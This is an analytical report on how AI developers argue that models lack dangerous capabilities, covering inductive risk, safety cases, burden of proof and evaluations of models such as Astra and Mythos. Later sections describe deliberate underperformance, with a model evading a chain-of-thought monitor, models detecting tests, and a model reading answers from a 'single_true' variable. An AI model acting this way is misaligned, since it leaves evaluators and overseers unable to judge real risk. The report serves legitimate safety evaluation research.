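The losses in the rule are averages over possible outcomes, since a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody ever uses to do harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a set of AI systems causes a catastrophe during a stated period. If a model with a certain ability would have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a catastrophe in that period, a limit of 0.1% allows a 5% chance that the model has the ability. If the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 2, the limit allows only a 0.2% chance that the model has it.

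Clymer and colleagues also recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes. Their example is a standard aviation chart that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity and marks which combinations are unacceptable. Regulators can use such a chart to set consistent limits without assigning a value to every accident, though whoever draws it has already weighed likelihood against severity.

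Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas's 2009 view that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". Some philosophers reply that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This mostly works for tests of AI models, because an evaluator can publish a likelihood ratio and each reader can combine it with their own prior odds and their own judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. But evaluators still make some choices that depend on the stakes, such as whether to count a half-useful answer as a success.

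Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the likelihood ratio, the detection rates used to calculate it, and the prior odds and severity of each kind of error used to set any threshold. Current reports fall well short of this. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

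Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Because fault-tolerant systems are expensive, testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

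Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking how well a clean record predicts the future. Suppose that the tester starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another thousand. To be confident that a ten-hour flight has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the tester needs about ten billion hours without failure. Anyone who is more confident after less testing must have had other grounds for confidence before testing began.

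Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. For one experimental program, the curve predicted that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, the last so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

The second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

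Testing at the required level cannot settle whether the versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really failed together once in ten million hours, the engineers' estimate would be wrong by a factor of a thousand, yet a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

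Systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 1.3 years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

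Elsewhere, engineers either required less reliability from the software or added other kinds of evidence. A plant can back up a complex protection program with a simple hard-wired system, so that a disaster requires both to fail. Engineers also prove parts of a program correct, analyse its code without running it, and check how carefully its developers worked. This takes a lot of work. Safety assurance for a system of about 20,000 lines on the Paris RER railway took 100 person-years. Butler and Finelli add that engineers cannot determine by experiment which of these approaches works best when extreme reliability is required, so they have to choose by extrapolation or non-experimental arguments.

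Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. They are harder to test in another, because users may deliberately look for inputs that make them fail. Aircraft software gets its inputs from the weather, the pilots and the aircraft itself, and these inputs aren't chosen to make it fail.

### Combining several null results

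If no single test is strong enough, a developer can combine several. Suppose that an expert prompt search, a benchmark and a fine-tuning test all fail to bring out an ability, with likelihood ratios of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. If the tests err independently, the ratios multiply:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006

This meets the threshold of 0.01. But the three tests might all use the same practice tasks, and those tasks might leave out the part of the dangerous job that the model does well. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that would make all three tests come out clean even for a capable model. Assuming that a model without the ability always gives clean results, the combined ratio is

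0.95 × 0.006 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.056

This is more than five times the threshold. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model has the ability is now about 5%, compared with 0.6% if the tests were independent.

Adding a fourth test with the same possible flaw hardly helps. Even with a strong ratio of 0.1, it lowers the total only from 0.056 to 0.051. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw to 1% would lower the total to 0.016 without any new test. To meet the threshold with the original three tests, the developer would have to reduce that chance to about 0.4%.

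Kaur describes a more worrying shared flaw, in which a model detects that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all the tests. Everything the evaluators observe then depends on that strategy, so no number of tests can reveal more about the model's abilities than the strategy allows.

### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs to support a claim about its protection software, one about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished product. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to calculate how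 much a second leg adds to confidence in a claim.

Their example is a system that should fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times a plant needs it. If it handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an engineer can have 99% confidence in the claim that it meets this target, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The table above has the same number for a rate of 1 in 1,000 against zero, because the calculation is the same. Suppose the engineer is only 99% sure that those assumptions about the tests hold. If the claim counts as false whenever they don't, the doubt about it roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and further testing can reduce only the original 1%.

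A second leg can reduce the remaining doubt if its assumptions are likely to hold when the first leg's assumptions fail. In the table, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. If the assumptions are true, a statistical leg still leaves a 10% doubt, while a mathematical proof leaves none.

| Argument | Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
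| One statistical leg | – | 81% |
| Two statistical legs | 10% | 81% |
| Two statistical legs | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two statistical legs | 1% | 89.1% |
| One statistical leg and one proof | 1% | 98.1% |

In the second row, the two legs always fail together, so the extra one adds nothing. The figures for two statistical legs are deliberately cautious because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs are no better than one. The proof adds more because it removes doubt about the evidence and some of the doubt about the assumptions. Alone, it would give 90%.

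Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs of a real argument, such as testing and proof, will seldom be independent. If engineers discovered that their tests did not resemble real use, they would have reason to wonder what else they had misunderstood, including the specification behind the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world checked one another's measurements and still overestimated how accurate those measurements were.

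Adding a second leg to a safety argument can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another on proof. In a fairly plausible case, the second leg cut the doubt to a third. In some others, a fully successful second leg left an expert less confident than before. They take no position on whether this happens in practice.

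Failing a test too completely could be evidence that a model has the ability being tested. If a model answers every four-option question on an exam wrongly, the score suggests that it knows the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would get about a quarter right. That casts doubt on its other failures too.

Evaluators should therefore choose lines of evidence that would fail for different reasons. A training record complements a prompt search because a model that underperforms in tests cannot change the record of what its developer left out of training. The two can still share a flaw. *Deep Ignorance* drew both its filter's blocklist and its test questions from the WMDP project, so both could have missed a dangerous topic that the project left out.

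Nobody has a settled way of estimating the chance of a shared flaw, and the 5% above is only an illustration. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than all its evidence could support, but leaves open how to combine evidence of different kinds.

### Who carries the burden of proof

People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which determines what happens when there isn't enough evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed US framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline, so missing evidence would count in favour of release.

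One side holds that whoever imposes a risk on others must show that it is small. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that high-risk industries with mature risk management already put this burden on the developer or manufacturer. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI developers should have to submit evidence of safety to a government or government-approved body for review.

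The decision rule also supports this view. Suppose a mistaken release would harm society 100 times as much as a needless delay, but the developer would bear only a hundredth of the harm from the release and all of the harm from the delay. The two mistakes would be equally bad for the developer, so it would release the model at even odds of being wrong. Society would want those odds to be no higher than 1 to 100.

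Opponents argue that a demand to prove a negative blocks useful systems along with dangerous ones, because nobody can meet it. Taken literally, the demand would amount to a ban on large models, because no one knows how to prove that such a model can never do harm.

Both views appeared in the debate over California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). An early version required developers to determine, before training a large model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. They had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications. By April 2024, amendments had made this determination optional, as a way to gain an exemption from some of the bill's duties.

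In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to certify a model before they could test it and imagine every bad outcome any user might cause. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), opponents predicted that the bill would hamper innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them.

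In *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Brookings rejected the claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. The bill's standard was reasonableness. But the complaint about timing had some merit, because there is no model to test before training. At that stage, a developer applying the decision rule has only prior odds, based on the planned size, the training data and the record of similar models.

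California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The Trump administration, meanwhile, regularly holds back new frontier models on criteria it has not specified, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A developer whose model is held back this way can't work out how much evidence would be enough.

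### Replies to both sides

The first side's principle sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a regulator can always ask for one more test. Delay also has drawbacks, some of which affect safety. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* worries that very strict rules could keep a responsible developer from being first and let a less responsible one get there instead. If so, that risk counts among the harms of wrongly rejecting a claim.

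Placing the burden on developers also lets the party with the most to gain choose the tests and write the argument. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that an independent team write a "risk case" against the system for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail.

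The reply to the second side is that regulators already put the burden of proof on the proposer without requiring the impossible. The US rule on food additives, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines safety as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" and states that science cannot establish absolute harmlessness.

Putting the burden of proof on the public can demand something equally impossible. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims who sue would have to prove negligence with evidence held inside the developer's laboratory. It proposes strict liability, under which they would not have to prove negligence. This would give developers a reason to treat more of the harm as their own cost, though no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

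With no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the decision rule depends only on the prior odds and the costs. At a cost ratio of 100, a model can go ahead untested if it has a one-in-1,000 chance of having the ability, but not if the chance is one in ten. The burden of proof should therefore grow as models become more capable, even if the potential harm stays the same.

Most of the remaining disagreement concerns what a developer would actually have to show. One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* proposes a "burden of evidence", which in practice would mean stating the resources spent on looking for problems and reporting that none turned up. For that to be useful, the statement needs a bound, a level of effort and an expiry date. For example:

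> Four teams working separately, each with 200 hours and $50,000 for fine-tuning, did not get the model to complete the task. The same procedure succeeded on 58 of 60 models known to have the ability. This claim expires after six months, or earlier if the model changes or someone publishes a stronger method.

This approach doesn't require proving a negative, and readers can calculate how strong the evidence is. Under the same starting assumption as before, finding 58 of 60 controls implies about a 4.8% chance of missing the next capable model. For a reader who starts at even odds that the model has the ability, a negative result is enough to accept the claim if wrongly accepting it would be no more than about 20 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. If the reader starts at a 10% chance instead, that limit rises to about 186 times.

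The same rule can set the expiry date. Suppose the evidence puts the odds that the claim is false at 1 to 400, the threshold is 1 to 100, and better tools and methods double the odds every six months. The claim then expires after a year. Nobody knows the true rate, so a developer should choose a shorter period and keep monitoring. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with regulators withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR finds that developers make related commitments in their own policies, to repeat evaluations at set times and not to underestimate a model's abilities.

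An expiry date is useful only if someone can act on it. Nobody can recall a model with public weights, so the evidence has to meet the threshold for as long as people are likely to use the model.

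## How developers argue that a model lacks an ability

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn its test results into a conclusion about risk. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for doing this in their 2024 work on safety cases. In an inability argument, the developer concludes that the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards. In a control argument, the developer relies on safeguards to stop the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but concludes that it will reliably behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

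Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and wrote in 2024 that developers were largely relying on it, often without saying so. If a model lacks an ability, it doesn't matter who uses the model or whether anyone bypasses its refusals.

### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues set out in full an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument starts with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and narrows it in four steps to a claim that tests can settle. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

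The first step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. This covers every attack by definition, but nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The developer instead promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. This part of the case is therefore not really an inability argument. It fails if the harm happens before monitoring detects the attack, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

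For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to test the system on at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that if it can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for the system. The list may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

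The third step replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag challenges. The system passes if it does not raise a non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer must assume that failure on the challenges predicts failure in a real attack, and that the human baselines are right, though volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. Evaluators may feel commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on.

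In the last step, developers run the tests and argue that a low score reflects a lack of ability. Goemans and colleagues consider two other explanations, weak elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Against weak elicitation, they recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even this could fall short, because a government with a private collection of software vulnerabilities might train the model on better examples than the evaluator had. They therefore suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave room for such gains. The template rests on the assumption that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate the model.

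The template treats every claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in later work. If an argument depends on six independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each assumption to be about 99.8% likely. A false assumption leaves the conclusion without support, though it doesn't make the model dangerous. Goemans and colleagues also chose not to set a numerical limit on risk because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. For the same reason, a developer would find it hard to apply the last section's cost-based threshold to such an argument.

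### Claims that developers could not make

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model could give the level of weapons-related help that requires them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports evidence including trials of how much the model helped people with a planning task, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, questions with images, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions.

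The following month, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Dataconomy that the company expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other tools, as High. OpenAI called the decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

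A developer that cannot rule out an ability has not shown that the model has it, though in one later case firmer evidence soon followed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the level above High. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model had reached Critical.

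The tests behind that decision show how much a negative finding can depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, giving it web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

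The two sets of targets differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer that had only Irregular's result could have argued that Astra fell short of Critical. OpenAI had reasoned similarly when it kept the previous generation, GPT-5.6, below Critical because those models could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish in its tests.

### OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical in biology

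OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but not as Critical. A Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without people. OpenAI bases its conclusion that Astra is not Critical mainly on four tests of biological prediction. The table gives the results, including those of a "helpful-only" version of Astra made to comply with requests that the released model refuses.

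| Test | Critical threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

The last three tests use unpublished laboratory data, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also argues that the SHP2 test is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at design, the harder task. The same reasoning applies to testing the easiest risk models first.

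The finding depends heavily on the thresholds. OpenAI set those for the three newer tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting them was difficult, that the results are preliminary, and that Astra's scores are only a lower bound on what the model could do. A score below a threshold therefore supports a negative finding only if better elicitation could not close the gap. The gap is wide on the coronavirus test, but Astra fell only 12% short on the AAV test.

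The four tests may also miss areas where the model is improving. Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four. But when SecureBio tested how well helpful-only versions of both models could rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

OpenAI handles refusals more cautiously. One of its tests for High has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, which would normally count as a fail, but it also refused many questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90%. This is an upper bound on Astra's score on the test as given, and showing that a model lacks an ability requires an upper bound. When OpenAI counted refusals this way, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High.

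A very low score can also indicate a problem with the test, as it did with one that OpenAI has now retired. Each task offered five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but the model wasn't told how many would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the less capable Sol scored 7.6%. If a task counts as correct only when the model names the true binder and no other protein, picking one protein at random would score 20% on average. Astra's zero is therefore probably due more to misjudging how many proteins to name than to a lack of biological knowledge. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true".

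### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

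For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company asked specialists to work with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, and had graders score their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

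These trials come closer to the real concern than a multiple-choice exam does, because they test people and the model together. But the trials were small. Even if each of 16 participants had written a separate report and none had scored high, as many as 17% of such reports could still score high. The teams also reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, which may have lowered the scores, so the trials could underestimate what a team with better tools would achieve.

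Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The criticism is fair because, unless someone specifies beforehand which feasibility score would cross the threshold, readers cannot work out how likely a dangerous model would have been to fail the test, and so cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. OpenAI's thresholds are rough, but outsiders can use them to see how close the model came.

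Anthropic sometimes supports a negative claim about a model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and, partly for that reason, rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low. This method saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second. A model that is weaker overall can also still be stronger at a particular task.

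### Margins and wider arguments

Anthropic has also come to rely less on any single yes-or-no finding. *Section 2*, which summarizes part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a February 2026 policy change that put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reflects this change. It makes eight claims about the risk from misaligned models. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. Others concern how likely the models are to misbehave and whether the company would stop the harm. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that it may have underestimated the covert capabilities, so it doesn't treat the first claim as settled.

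Google instead builds a margin into its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy that sets its capability thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update added "tracked" levels, which call for an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. If Google slightly underestimates a model that is near the critical level, some safeguards should already be in place. The margin works only if the tests reliably detect the lower level. A test that fails to bring out any of a capable model's ability would miss both levels.

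### Whether a developer would notice underperformance

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models then could deliberately underperform to deceive evaluators. OpenAI's tests of Astra make that assumption harder to rely on. When researchers told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test from earlier sections, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They then used a monitoring program to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

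When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a software-engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra lowered its WMDP score because the researchers told it to, so this isn't evidence that it held back in the biology tests. But it weakens any argument that someone would have noticed if it had. The drop on WMDP was 19% of the original score, more than the 12% by which Astra missed the AAV threshold. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that undetected underperformance could be large enough to matter.

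Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, although it had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) in its assessment of weapons-related risks. Developers increasingly test for sandbagging, but a monitor that misses it when a model has been instructed to sandbag provides little reassurance.

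### Where inability arguments survive

Heidecke's forecast proved right within a month, and the leading developers have since stopped claiming that their best models cannot give novices meaningful help in biology. The change came later in cybersecurity but went further. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that field. Six months later, Astra reached Critical, the level above High.

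For these abilities, developers now rely on safeguards and on limiting who can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The strength of this control argument depends on how well the safeguards and access checks work.

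Developers still argue that their leading models fall below the higher thresholds in biology and in the automation of AI research. In OpenAI's tests of AI research, Astra found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments but remained below OpenAI's High threshold. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, though some parts of the work are becoming automated.

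A model might be unable to replace researchers and still make them much faster, so these are separate claims. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, citing an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Google's finding also concerns what has happened so far, which depends on how people have used the model as well as on what it can do.

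Inability arguments are failing even for smaller models. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model designed for quick answers, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The argument is easier to make for narrow models. For example, a program that only turns speech into text fits few of the risk models in a cyber safety case.

Open-weight developers have the greatest need to show that a model lacks an ability, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested largely on a finding that even altered versions stayed below its High capability threshold. If an open-weight model reaches the level at which developers of closed models could no longer make this argument, its developer cannot simply argue instead that safeguards control the risk, as Anthropic did with Fable. It would have to argue, as was done for Inkling, that the model adds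 little risk beyond that of existing ones.

### What the law asks for

The laws and codes now in force mostly regulate how developers test and what they publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers can help show that they comply by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Signatories also agree to use elicitation strong enough to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, and to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

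METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might write such duties into a policy. It has separate standards for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, choosing tests and running them rigorously. However, the EU rules don't specify a number of trials, a detection rate on positive controls or a level of confidence. Two companies could therefore report the same negative finding based on very different amounts of evidence.

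California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law does not specify how much testing makes it reasonable to state that a model cannot do something dangerous.
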